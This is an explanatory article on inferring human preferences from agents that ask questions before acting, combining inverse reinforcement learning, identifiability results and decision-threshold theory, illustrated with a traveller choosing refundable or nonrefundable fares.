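# Inferring human preferences from agents that ask before they act

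## The inference problem and the three ways questions enter it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour. It represents those preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent might take in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem as IRL, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two traditions arrived at matching formulas. The largest application they know of is at Google Maps, where a team fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

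Most of these methods assume that the agent acts on what it already knows. But many agents first ask a question, run a test or look something up, and then act on the answer.

Suppose a traveller has a meeting abroad next month. Her assistant finds two fares on the same flight, one nonrefundable at $240 and one fully refundable at $320, and asks, "Refundable or not?" She answers "refundable", and the assistant books the $320 fare. What does the booking show about her preferences?

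The booking is weaker evidence of her preferences than it seems. If she cancels with probability p, the refundable fare costs her 320 × (1 − p) on average, so a traveller who cares only about average cost prefers it whenever p is above one quarter. A traveller who hates losing money might prefer it when p is one in twenty. The same booking therefore fits a relaxed person whose meeting may well be cancelled and a cautious person whose meeting will probably go ahead. The assistant also asked about refunds but not departure times, so if the flight leaves at six in the morning, the booking is poor evidence that she likes early flights.

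### Who asks, who acts and who infers

The inference problem has three roles. The principal has the preferences, the acting agent asks questions and then acts, and the observer tries to infer the principal's preferences from a record of the behaviour. Questions enter the problem in three ways, depending on who fills these roles.

In arrangement A, the principal is also the acting agent. The traveller phones her client to ask whether the meeting is going ahead, then buys her own ticket. The call and the purchase both reflect the same person's wants and beliefs. Since calling takes effort, her call suggests that the reply could have changed what she bought. The gain she expects from hearing the reply before buying is called the value of information.

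In arrangement B an assistant asks the principal and then acts for her, as with the refundable fare. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which examines how clarifying questions affect people's dealings with language models, includes a trip-planning task with a question of this sort, about whether the user wants a quieter hotel with more character but a longer walk with the bags, or a central one on a livelier street with traffic noise at the front. Here the question reflects what the assistant is unsure of, and the answer reflects what the principal wants. Sometimes an assistant asks because its developer told it to. An agent prompt printed in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the model to seek clarification before acting whenever the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details. A question from such an agent is evidence about what the agent found unclear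 and what its developer told it to do, but only weak evidence about how much the principal cares.

In arrangement C, the observer itself asks the questions. Researchers call this active IRL when the observer picks the situations in which a person demonstrates what to do. Demonstrations take effort, so Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select the scenarios expected to give the most information about the reward. They request longer stretches of behaviour, whereas most earlier work requested one action in one state at a time. The observer can also ask for direct comparisons. The robot in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) first watches demonstrations and then chooses its own preference questions, favouring those whose answers it cannot predict but the person can easily give. The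 observer learns nothing about the principal from its own choice of question, but that choice determines which of her preferences the data can provide evidence about.

B and C can overlap. An assistant that books the hotel and also stores the answer to predict next year's trip is both the acting agent and the observer.

### Facts, wants and what the record contains

A question can be about facts, such as whether a meeting will go ahead, or about wants, such as whether the principal prefers somewhere quiet or somewhere central. The answer to a factual question changes the situation in which the principal or her assistant chooses, and her preference has to be inferred from what happens next. A stated want is direct evidence of her preference, but it is only as reliable as her understanding of the options and her willingness to say what she thinks.

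Real questions often mix wants with beliefs about facts. A traveller's answer to "Refundable or not?" depends partly on how likely she thinks she is to cancel. In the hotel question, the assistant mentions that the central hotel has traffic noise, which the user may not have known. Her answer therefore shows what she wants given the question, and might differ from what she would have booked alone. The same task also requires the room to cost less than $360 before tax, including mandatory fees, so her choice is no evidence about how she would rank a $400 room.

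A full record of an episode contains what the assistant believed before it asked, its question, the answer, and its act. An observer rarely has all four. An airline's sales data contain only the act, while a chat log adds the question and answer but not the assistant's prior beliefs.

| Part of the record | What it can reveal | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before asking | How likely the acting agent thought each answer was | Caution and pessimism look the same |
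| Question | What the acting agent did not know, and which options it put forward | A choice between two options looks like a choice from the whole market |
| Answer | The facts on which the agent acted, or a stated want | A well-informed act looks like a gamble, or a want looks like the assistant's guess |
| Act | Which option came out ahead, given everything above | Stated wants remain, with no choice to check them against |

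Missing beliefs are a general problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL applied to travel, warns that when the observer leaves relevant states out of the model, the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that are not preferences. Suppose the traveller put her chance of cancelling at one in three, which makes the refundable fare cheaper on average. An observer who assumes she put it at one in twenty will conclude that she strongly dislikes risk.

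### Reward functions and noisy choice

The standard model is a Markov decision process. The agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which yields a reward r(s,a) and leads to a next state s′ with some probability. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for arriving one step later. The value of an action combines what it yields now with what it makes possible afterwards:

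Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value the agent can expect from the next state onwards, and E denotes an average over the possible next states.

When an agent can ask questions, the model's state must include the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust argue that this holds for any decision maker who learns along the way, because the model has to track how her beliefs change as evidence comes in. Asking about a fact is then an action that changes the agent's beliefs but not the flight or the meeting.

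A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest Q. People don't, so most IRL methods assume some noise. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and β sets the amount of noise. If one fare is worth 1 more than the only alternative, the traveller picks it 50 percent of the time at β = 0, 73 percent at β = 1, and 95 percent at β = 3.

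The meaning of the noise is less settled than the formula. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent makes no errors. She acts on considerations that she sees and the observer does not, so her choices only look random from outside. In the machine-learning version, the agent values varied behaviour for its own sake. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under matching normalisations the two accounts generate exactly the same distribution of behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. On the economists' reading, when an agent asks a question and the observer never sees the answer, that answer is another hidden consideration, and its effect will look like noise even if the agent acted on it with perfect consistency.

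Inference can still work when behaviour is noisy. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) compute a probability distribution over an agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. They report recovering these preferences accurately even when the agent's actions were suboptimal by those preferences.

### What no amount of behaviour can settle

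A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it under the stated model. Usually the data would only narrow it to a set of possible reward functions, which makes it partially identifiable. Two ambiguities appear in almost every version of the problem.

*Positive scaling.* Replace r with 2r and β with β/2: the product βQ stays the same, and so does every choice probability.

*Potential shaping* replaces r(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. This lowers every Q(s,a) by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in s, so the behaviour does not change.

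The second one works because choice depends only on differences between actions, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out. Suppose the state "knows the answer" has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. Asking now earns a bonus of γ, and any action that leaves the informed state brings a penalty of 1, which is worth γ when discounted back to the moment of asking, so the two cancel. An observer therefore can't distinguish someone who enjoys finding out and then mildly resents having to act from someone who feels neither and asks only to make a better decision.

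*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) determines exactly how large the set of reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour is, for an agent of the machine-learning type whose noise level the observer knows. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. Behaviour supplies two independent probabilities per state, 20 in all, which leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state. These 10 numbers are the potential. The paper proves that each assignment of values to the states corresponds to exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour, and that no other reward functions produce it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the agent never reaches.

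One remedy, common in economics, is to assume that one action in each state has zero reward. Kang shows that the behaviour, the discount factor and the transition probabilities then determine the rest of the reward function. For the traveller, the reference action might be staying at home. This assumption selects one reward function from the set. If staying at home is actually pleasant in some states and miserable in others, the selected function still reproduces her behaviour but differs from her true reward function.

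Cao and colleagues narrow the set by showing that the reward is determined up to an added constant if the observer also sees behaviour under the same reward function but with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment. This works because behaviour in one environment mixes immediate reward with the value of what comes later, and changing what comes later separates the two. In the 10-state example, the two sets of behaviour yield 30 equations in 20 unknowns, which is enough if the actions differ enough in their effects. Two environments that barely differ will formally satisfy the theorem, but small errors in estimating the behaviour then become large errors in the reward. The theorem also requires that the preferences stayed the same. If the traveller's tastes changed between the two trips, there may be no single reward that fits both.

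The leftover constant matters more when agents ask, because asking makes an episode longer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that a constant shift is harmless only when episodes have a fixed or otherwise controlled length. If we add 1 to the reward of every step until the ticket is booked, an agent that asks first receives the bonus twice instead of once. An observer who learns a reward from episodes of equal length, and gets it right up to a constant, can therefore predict far too much asking or far too little.

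### When an inference is valid

An inference about preferences is valid when the inferred set of reward functions contains the principal's true preferences and is narrow enough for the intended use. The set of all possible reward functions always contains the true preferences but is too broad to be useful. A single reward function is easy to act on but may be wrong, typically because the inference assumed an incorrect model of behaviour (misspecification).

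The second condition depends on how the inferred reward function will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024) define it precisely in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same output in that application. The observer therefore only needs to find a set of reward functions that lead to the same output, without identifying the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes the same approach to interacting agents, and requires only that the learned reward approximately preserve their strategic behaviour.

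A learned reward function is easiest to use for predicting behaviour in the environment where the observer learned it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the Boltzmann model is correct, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all possible courses of action there in the same order, so differences in scaling and shaping do no harm.

Predicting a new situation is much harder. Skalse and Abate find that if the transition probabilities differ at all between the old environment and the new one, some fitting rewards disagree in the new environment as much as the paper's measure of distance allows. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments. These are worst-case results, so they rule out a guarantee, though a particular guess may still do well. But such disagreement can arise in an ordinary way. If the meeting falls through with probability one quarter,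 a refund clause worth 4 to the traveller when it falls through and nothing otherwise has an average value of 1. So does a clause worth 1 to her in either case, perhaps because she likes the feeling of flexibility. Her purchases look identical under both. If the probability rises to one half, the averages become 2 and 1.

A question about facts can sometimes supply the missing variation. If the traveller calls her client first and learns that the meeting is certain, then on the first account she has no use for the clause, but on the second she still pays up to 1 for it. An observer can tell which account is right from the reply and the purchase together, but not from the purchase alone.

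Acting for the person sets another standard, which an assistant can sometimes meet without knowing all of the person's preferences. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for assistants that face incomplete preferences. The assistant should list the acceptable actions under each preference ordering that remains possible, and act if some action appears on every list. In one of the paper's examples, a group choosing an apartment has left one comparison open. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant has no reason to ask. If each ordering has acceptable apartments but no apartment is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If no apartment meets the budget and the commute limit, knowing more about the group's preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose changing the requirements.

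By this rule, an assistant that finds the refundable fare on sale for $240 should book it without asking, even if it knows almost nothing about the traveller's attitude to risk, because that attitude doesn't affect the choice. At $320 it does, so the assistant needs to know more about her, the meeting, or both.

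## What a single decision to ask reveals

Whether the traveller phones her client before buying a ticket is evidence of how much she would mind buying the wrong one, and it is sometimes better evidence than which ticket she buys.

A small constructed example shows how much an observer can learn from that choice. Its figures come from direct calculation, not from a published study.

### When a question is worth its cost

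In state 1 the meeting goes ahead, and in state 2 it falls through. The traveller gives state 2 a probability of p. Act 1 is buying a nonrefundable ticket, which costs her L2 in state 2 because she loses the fare. Act 2 is buying a refundable ticket, which costs her L1 in state 1 because she paid extra for a refund she didn't need. The right ticket costs her nothing extra. She can also phone the client first, at a cost of c, and the client's answer is always correct.

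If she buys at once, she expects to lose pL2 with act 1 and (1 − p)L1 with act 2. If she phones, she always buys the right ticket and loses only c. An agent that minimises its expected loss therefore asks when c is below both pL2 and (1 − p)L1, which means when

c/L2 < p < 1 − c/L1

This range of beliefs is the asking region. If L1 = 5, L2 = 20 and c = 1, it runs from 0.05 to 0.8. With one unit worth $10, these numbers fit a nonrefundable fare of $200, a refundable fare of $250 and a phone call that the traveller would pay $10 to avoid.

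| Probability that the meeting is off | Expected loss from act 1 | Expected loss from act 2 | Loss from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 4.85 | 1 | Act 1 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Act 2 |

Ignoring the cost of the call, the answer is worth the loss the traveller would expect if she took the better of the two acts without it. That value peaks at 4, when p = 0.2, so she would never call if the call cost more than 4. At the same belief, a traveller without a phone would switch from act 1 to act 2, because pL2 and (1 − p)L1 are equal there. In general, the switch comes at p = L1/(L1 + L2). An agent that ever asks will therefore ask at this belief, where it would otherwise be indifferent between the two acts.

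Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient before treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing, and between the two she should test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the availability of a test splits a single treatment threshold into these two.

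### Reading the losses from the edges

Pauker and Kassirer start with the benefits and harms and calculate where a doctor should test. An observer who wants to infer preferences reverses the calculation. The lower edge of the asking region is at c/L2, so an edge at 0.05 means that L2 is 20 times c. The upper edge is at 1 − c/L1, so an edge at 0.8 means that L1 is 5 times c. An agent that cannot ask has only its switch at 0.2, so the observer learns only that L1 is a quarter of L2.

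The additional number measures the stakes. Suppose a second traveller has L1 = 50, L2 = 200 and the same c = 1. Without a phone she would also switch at 0.2, so her purchases would match the first traveller's at every belief. With a phone she would ask whenever p is between 0.005 and 0.98. An observer would need to know the stakes to predict what happens if the cost of a call rises to 4, because the first traveller would stop calling, while the second would still call at any belief between 0.02 and 0.92.

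Multiplying L1, L2 and c by the same number moves neither edge, so the observer can infer the losses from behaviour alone only in units of c, the cost of asking. If it knows c in dollars, it can convert the losses to dollars. The traveller's call costs $10, so her edges imply that L2 is $200, the same as the fare she would lose. If her lower edge were at 0.025 instead, L2 would be $400, and the observer could conclude that she minds losing $200 about as much as most people would mind losing $400.

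This works only if the cost of asking and the losses are in the same units and add up. That assumption is standard in economics, for example in *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), where the agent picks the source of information with the highest expected payoff after subtracting its cost. But c must be the cost as the agent feels it. If the traveller is also embarrassed to ask her client, and avoiding that embarrassment is worth another $10 to her, the same edges imply losses of $400 and $100. An observer who counts only the $10 of effort would get the right ratio but estimate both losses at half their true size.

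Some preferences stay hidden even when c is known, because choices depend only on differences between actions. If a cancelled meeting would also lose the traveller an important client, that loss is the same whichever ticket she holds and whether or not she phones, so it doesn't affect her behaviour here.

An observer rarely sees the edges directly. It sees separate decisions, each made at some belief p, and each one supplies two inequalities.

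| What the agent does at belief p | What follows about the losses |
|---|---|
| Asks | L2/c ≥ 1/p and L1/c ≥ 1/(1 − p) |
| Takes act 1 without asking | L2/c ≤ 1/p and L1/L2 ≥ p/(1 − p) |
| Takes act 2 without asking | L1/c ≤ 1/(1 − p) and L1/L2 ≤ p/(1 − p) |

If the traveller asks when p = 0.5, each mistake must cost her at least twice as much as the call. That is a weak conclusion, but a purchase made without asking gives no lower bound on the stakes at all. If she also asks when p = 0.06 but buys the nonrefundable ticket without asking when p = 0.04, then L2, the loss from buying it mistakenly, must be between about 17 and 25 times c, the cost of the call.

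High stakes are harder to measure precisely. When an agent asks at very low probabilities, an observer can tell that it regards a mistake as terrible, but can estimate only roughly how terrible. For example, when L2 is 200 times c, the lower edge is at 0.005, and an observer who can place that edge only between 0.001 and 0.009 will conclude that L2 is between 111 and 1,000 times c.

### The beliefs behind the edges

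All of these calculations require the observer to know p, the agent's own estimate of the probability. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, which estimates doctors' treatment thresholds from their recommendations alone, shows one way to avoid this requirement. The method replaces p with an objective estimate of each patient's risk, partly because doctors as a group are not good at estimating risk. In simulated cases of ocular hypertension (raised pressure in the eye), some doctors recommended treatment for most patients and others for almost none.

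That avoids asking doctors for numbers they can't give reliably, but a threshold in objective risk may not be the threshold in the doctor's mind. Suppose the traveller always thinks cancellation is twice as likely as it really is. She starts phoning when the true probability is 0.025, because she believes it is 0.05. An observer who uses the true probability will conclude that L2 is 40 times c, double the real figure. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer who already knows the reward can estimate beliefs instead. In their example, a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and the observer can estimate the server's beliefs given some restrictions on what they might be. Estimating rewards and beliefs together requires more information.

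The losses must also stay the same while p varies. If the traveller is least sure about meetings with her most important clients, and also minds mistakes most when she visits them, her two edges come from different sets of losses. Combining the edges then gives a ratio that describes neither set.

*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* measured both thresholds by having clinicians judge written cases. Before the clinicians saw the result of a home test, they moved from doing nothing to testing at an influenza probability of 23.7 percent, and from testing to treating immediately at 62.8 percent. After they saw the result, the thresholds were 26.3 and 59.4 percent. This is roughly what the model predicts, since new evidence should change clinicians' beliefs about how likely a patient is to have influenza, but not the thresholds.

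Putting the first pair of numbers into the formulas for a perfect test gives a rough estimate of the losses, though this calculation is not in the study. By this estimate, the loss from leaving influenza untreated is about 4.2 times the loss from testing, and the loss from treating someone needlessly is about 2.7 times. Both figures are underestimates, because real tests make mistakes, which gives clinicians less reason to order them. The thresholds are also averages over many clinicians, who probably disagree about the losses.

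### Why uncertain decisions show more

An observer can therefore recover the losses with enough observations near each edge. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows how many observations are enough when the agent cannot ask. It uses inverse decision theory, which takes a series of yes-or-no decisions and infers how the decision maker weighs two kinds of mistake.

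Laidlaw and Russell's main example is an emergency doctor who uses evidence, such as a patient's records, to decide whether to treat the patient for a heart attack. The observer knows how the evidence relates to the probability of a heart attack, and sees both the evidence and the decision in a number of independent cases. Each of the four possible outcomes has its own loss, but Laidlaw and Russell prove that these losses affect her decisions only through one number, called t here. This is the probability of a heart attack at which she switches from not treating to treating. In the traveller's case, t is L1/(L1 + L2), or 0.2.

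Each decision then gives a bound on t. If the doctor treats at a probability of 0.6, t is at most 0.6, and if she doesn't treat at 0.3, t is above 0.3. But if she is always certain, the observer learns nothing new, only that t is between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell illustrate this with a traveller who might have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine him if a perfectly accurate test came back negative, so that decision shows nothing about how anyone weighs public health against individual freedom. But if he has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently.

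Surprisingly, an agent's uncertainty makes its preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what the agent believes.

The theorem makes this precise. Let d be roughly the density of cases near the threshold, so that a decision falls within a small distance ε above t with probability at least dε, and within ε below t with probability at least dε. Then any estimate consistent with all m decisions is within ε of t, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

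m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(dε)

The estimate must be above every belief at which the doctor declined to treat, and no higher than any belief at which she treated. So it is within ε of t if at least one observed case falls in the interval of length ε just below t and at least one falls in the interval of length ε just above it. For each interval, the chance that all m cases miss it is at most (1 − dε)^m, and the formula makes that chance at most δ/2.

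With beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to place t within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, because in some problems any method needs at least ln(1/(2δ))/(8dε) decisions. When beliefs are spread evenly, this lower bound is only 6, far below 74, but both bounds grow in proportion to 1/d as cases near the threshold become rarer. When the agent is never uncertain, any method will miss some value of t by almost a quarter at least half the time, however many decisions it uses.

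The doctor need not be perfectly rational. She might, for example, consider only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same bound holds, with her probability replaced by the probability supported by the evidence she uses. If the observer doesn't know what she ignores, it may still be able to recover t under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

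The observer must assume more than that the traveller's average loss is close to the minimum. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case in which a single pattern of decisions is optimal for one value of t and nearly optimal for a very different one, because few cases fall between the two values and mistakes there add little to the average. Similarly, a traveller who is rarely near an edge of her asking region could decide almost at random whether to phone there and still do nearly as well on average. The observer therefore needs a separate model of the noise in her decisions to ask.

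The framework also requires the observer to know the true distribution of cases and the decision maker to minimise expected loss, which real people often don't do.

### What asking removes from the record

Laidlaw and Russell's doctor cannot order a test, but if she could, she would use it in exactly the cases that the theorem needs. The traveller's example shows this. When a call costs just under 4, the traveller phones only when p is very close to 0.2. At a cost of 3 she phones between 0.15 and 0.4, at a cost of 1 between 0.05 and 0.8, and at a cost of 0.1 between 0.005 and 0.98. The lower the cost, the wider the range around her switching point in which she never buys a ticket on her prior belief alone. In the theorem's notation, d is 0 for her unassisted purchases, and collecting more of them won't help.

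The observer can still get this information from her choice to phone, which has two thresholds of its own. The proof of the theorem also applies to each of these thresholds, provided that the observer sees cases on both sides of it. If beliefs are spread evenly, 439 decisions locate both thresholds to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. For the traveller, this puts L2 between about 17 and 25 times c, and L1 between about 4.8 and 5.3 times c.

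It also puts L1/L2 between 0.19 and 0.32. An agent that couldn't ask would give a better estimate of this ratio, since 369 decisions would locate its switch to within 0.01 and put the ratio between 0.23 and 0.27. So asking makes the relative size of the two losses somewhat harder to learn, but makes it possible to learn their absolute size. This trade is good for the observer only if it records the questions and uses them.

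Suppose the traveller phones, learns that the meeting is off and buys the refundable ticket. Her purchase isn't evidence that she is cautious, because anyone who prefers the right ticket to the wrong one would do the same, whether the mistake would cost them $1 or $10,000. After a perfect answer, the final act shows only that L1 and L2 are positive, so all the information about their size comes from the decision to ask.

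An observer might drop the cases where the traveller asked a question and study only her unassisted choices, reasoning that these show what she does by herself. It then sees her buy nonrefundable tickets at probabilities below 0.05 and refundable ones above 0.8, with no choices in between. Her switching point could be anywhere in that gap, so L1/L2 could be anywhere between about 0.05 and 4. If the observer guesses the middle of the gap, 0.425, it will estimate the ratio as 0.74, about three times the true value.

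Suppose an airline sees a traveller's purchases but not her phone calls, and both know that her meetings fall through half the time. She phones every time, so she buys a refundable ticket on half her trips and a nonrefundable one on the other half. If the airline assumes that she acts on her prior belief of 0.5, it will conclude that she is indifferent between the two tickets, and therefore that L1 = L2, when in fact L2 is four times L1.

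A good statistical fit offers little protection against this last mistake. Anywhere in the asking region, the traveller takes act 2 with probability p, because that is how often the client reports that the meeting is off. A Boltzmann model with equal losses, L1 = L2 = L, and βL = 2 predicts almost the same behaviour. It puts the probability of act 2 at 31 percent when p = 0.3 and 69 percent when p = 0.7, and it is never off by much more than three percentage points for p between 0.2 and 0.8. An airline using this model would wrongly infer that a perfectly consistent customer with lopsided preferences was noisy and had balanced ones.

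The traveller's rate of buying refundable tickets jumps at the edges of the asking region, from 0 to 5 percent at p = 0.05 and from 80 to 100 percent at p = 0.8. An observer that suspected hidden phone calls could infer the region from these jumps if it had enough data across the whole range of beliefs and knew that the answers were perfect. Data at only one belief would not show the jumps.

Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, work out what an observer can still conclude in that situation. They consider an analyst who sees how often someone takes each action, but not what that person learned first or which state turned out to hold. For which preferences and prior beliefs could the observed frequencies come from a rational agent with some source of information? With two states and two acts, their condition reduces to

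vt ≤ p ≤ v + (1 − v)t

where v is how often the agent takes act 2 and t is again the switching belief. The reasoning is that the agent's beliefs after learning must average out to its prior belief. It takes act 2 only when its updated belief is at least t, and act 1 only when it is at most t, which limits what the average can be.

If p and v are both 0.5, the condition holds for every possible t. The airline's data therefore fit any ratio of L1 to L2, and it concluded that the two are equal only because it assumed she hadn't asked anyone. If she had instead bought refundable tickets on 80 percent of trips, t could be at most 0.625, and L1 at most 1.67 times L2. The observer learns something in this case because she takes act 2 more often than state 2 occurs, so she must sometimes choose it just to be safe, which an agent with perfect answers never has to do.

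*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) examines pretrial release decisions by New York City judges, who may learn something useful from talking to a defendant in court that no dataset contains. A researcher who sees a strange pattern of releases can't immediately tell whether the judge predicts badly, has unusual preferences or knows something extra. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's preferences, any pattern of choices is consistent with rational behaviour.

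He solves this by assuming that some characteristics, such as a record of past misconduct before trial, affect only the judge's beliefs about the risk and not how much she minds each kind of mistake. He also needs limits on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, which he gets from the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. He estimates that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. That estimate is reliable only if he is right about which characteristics affect a judge's preferences, and he can't learn that from the release decisions alone. An observer with a record of the judge's questions would at least know when she had looked for more information.

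### Answers that can be wrong

Real answers are rarely perfect. Suppose the client's assistant picks up the phone, and is right 90 percent of the time whichever state holds. If the traveller follows the answer, she now expects to lose

c + 0.1 × [pL2 + (1 − p)L1]

At p = 0.5, phoning costs her 1 + 0.1 × 12.5 = 2.25 on average. Buying a refundable ticket at once would cost 2.5 on average, so she should still phone, though the call now saves her only 0.25 instead of 1.5.

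At p = 0.8 the call is worthless because she would buy the refundable ticket whatever the assistant said. Even if the assistant reports that the meeting is going ahead, her probability that it is off falls only to about 0.31, which is still above her switching point of 0.2. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes the same situation in medicine. If a patient is likely enough to have tuberculosis, even a negative Xpert result leaves the probability above the treatment threshold, so the doctor should treat without testing.

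The observer can learn about c from her decision not to phone only if she would have phoned had the call been free. This is true at p = 0.6, where an answer that the meeting is going ahead would change her purchase. She doesn't phone because the call saves her only 0.6 on average, which is less than it costs. At p = 0.8 she wouldn't phone even if the call were free, so the observer learns nothing about c.

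With the less reliable answer, the asking region shrinks from 0.05–0.8 to about 0.08–0.54. An observer who still assumes perfect answers will infer from these edges that L2 = 12.3c and L1 = 2.2c, when the true values are 20c and 5c. It will think the traveller cares less about mistakes than she does, when she actually asks less because she doesn't trust the assistant very much. If the observer knows how reliable the answers are, the two edges give it two equations that it can solve for the true L1/c and L2/c. If it doesn't, it can estimate the reliability from how often the answers turn out to be right, or from how often each answer is given. At p = 0.1, for instance, a perfect source reports a cancellation 10 percent of the time and the assistant 18 percent.

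Unreliable answers make the final act informative to the observer again. After the call the traveller is still somewhat uncertain, so her purchase reflects her losses as well as the facts. Suppose the observer knows her beliefs before and after every call and looks only at what she buys. She sometimes buys a nonrefundable ticket when the chance of cancellation is as high as 0.11, and sometimes a refundable one when it is as low as 0.44. The observer can then place L1/L2 between about 0.13 and 0.79. With perfect answers, the same observer could place it only between 0.05 and 4.

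## Theorems on agents that gather information

An observer rarely knows what an agent believed after each answer, and often doesn't know that the agent asked anything, but may later find out what the true answer was. For example, an airline can't hear the traveller's phone calls, but if it can match her purchases with the meetings that took place, it can work out how often she bought each ticket when the meeting was on and when it was off. Several theorems show what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences from such a record. They apply to arrangement A, in which the person who gathers the information also has the preferences and acts on them.

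The theorems grew out of research on rational inattention, a model in which an agent chooses how much to learn by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the time, effort or money it takes to get information. A phone call, an hour of reading and a second look at a calendar all count as gathering information about the state of the world, and the observer doesn't need to know which the agent used.

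### Two conditions for optimal learning

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives a test of whether an agent's apparent mistakes could come from sensible but costly learning. Let μ(x) be the prior probability of state x, P(a | x) the probability that the agent takes act a when the state is x, and U(a,x) the payoff. The observer knows μ and P.

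The first condition is that no switch of acts would have paid. For every act a that the agent takes, and every alternative b,

Σ μ(x) P(a | x) [U(a,x) − U(b,x)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the states. Take all the occasions on which the traveller bought a nonrefundable ticket. If she would have done better on average by buying a refundable one on every one of them, she was not making the best use of what she knew.

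Suppose that half of her meetings fall through, and that she buys the right ticket 80 percent of the time whether or not the meeting goes ahead. The right ticket is worth u to her when the meeting goes ahead and v when it falls through, and the wrong ticket is worth nothing. When she buys the nonrefundable ticket, it is the right one 80 percent of the time, so she gets 0.8u on average. The refundable ticket would have given her 0.2v, so v is at most 4u. When she buys the refundable ticket, she gets 0.8v on average, and the nonrefundable ticket would have given her 0.2u, so v is at least u/4. The ratio v/u therefore lies between 1/4 and 4.

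Here u and v are the losses that the right ticket avoids, called L1 and L2 in the earlier example. Their true ratio was 4, which is at the edge of the range because she switches tickets at exactly a 20 percent chance of cancellation. Without a record of the outcomes, any ratio would fit, as Doval and colleagues showed.

The range widens as the agent becomes better informed. At 55 percent accuracy, v/u must be between 0.82 and 1.22, but at 99 percent it can be anywhere from 1/99 to 99. Laidlaw and Russell found the same effect. The range also shifts when the agent makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If the traveller buys the right ticket 95 percent of the time when the meeting is off but only 65 percent of the time when it is on, v/u is between 0.37 and 13. This suggests but does not prove that she minds losing a fare more than overpaying.

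The second condition compares decision problems, such as cheap trips and expensive ones. Let G₁(2) be the payoff that the agent could expect in problem 1, before paying for information, if it had the information it gathered in problem 2 and used it as well as possible. Define the other combinations in the same way. Then no exchange of information between the problems may raise the total payoff:

G₁(1) + G₂(2) ≥ G₁(2) + G₂(1)

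With more than two problems, the same must hold for every cycle in which each problem takes over the information gathered in the next.

To derive the condition, suppose the information costs K₁ in problem 1 and K₂ in problem 2. An agent that chose optimally in each problem satisfies G₁(1) − K₁ ≥ G₁(2) − K₂ and G₂(2) − K₂ ≥ G₂(1) − K₁. Adding the inequalities cancels the costs, so the observer can check the condition without knowing them. Caplin and Dean also prove the converse, that if the record satisfies both conditions, some cost of information makes the behaviour optimal.

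With symmetric payoffs the second condition becomes very simple. Let a right decision be worth s and a wrong one nothing, and let q be the share of right decisions. The condition is then

(s₁ − s₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0

so accuracy must not fall when the stakes rise. Suppose the traveller is right 80 percent of the time when $5 is at stake and 70 percent of the time when $20 is. She earns 4 + 14 = $18 over one trip of each kind. If she had exchanged the two kinds of information, she would have earned 3.50 + 16 = $19.50 and paid exactly as much for it, so no cost of information can explain what she did.

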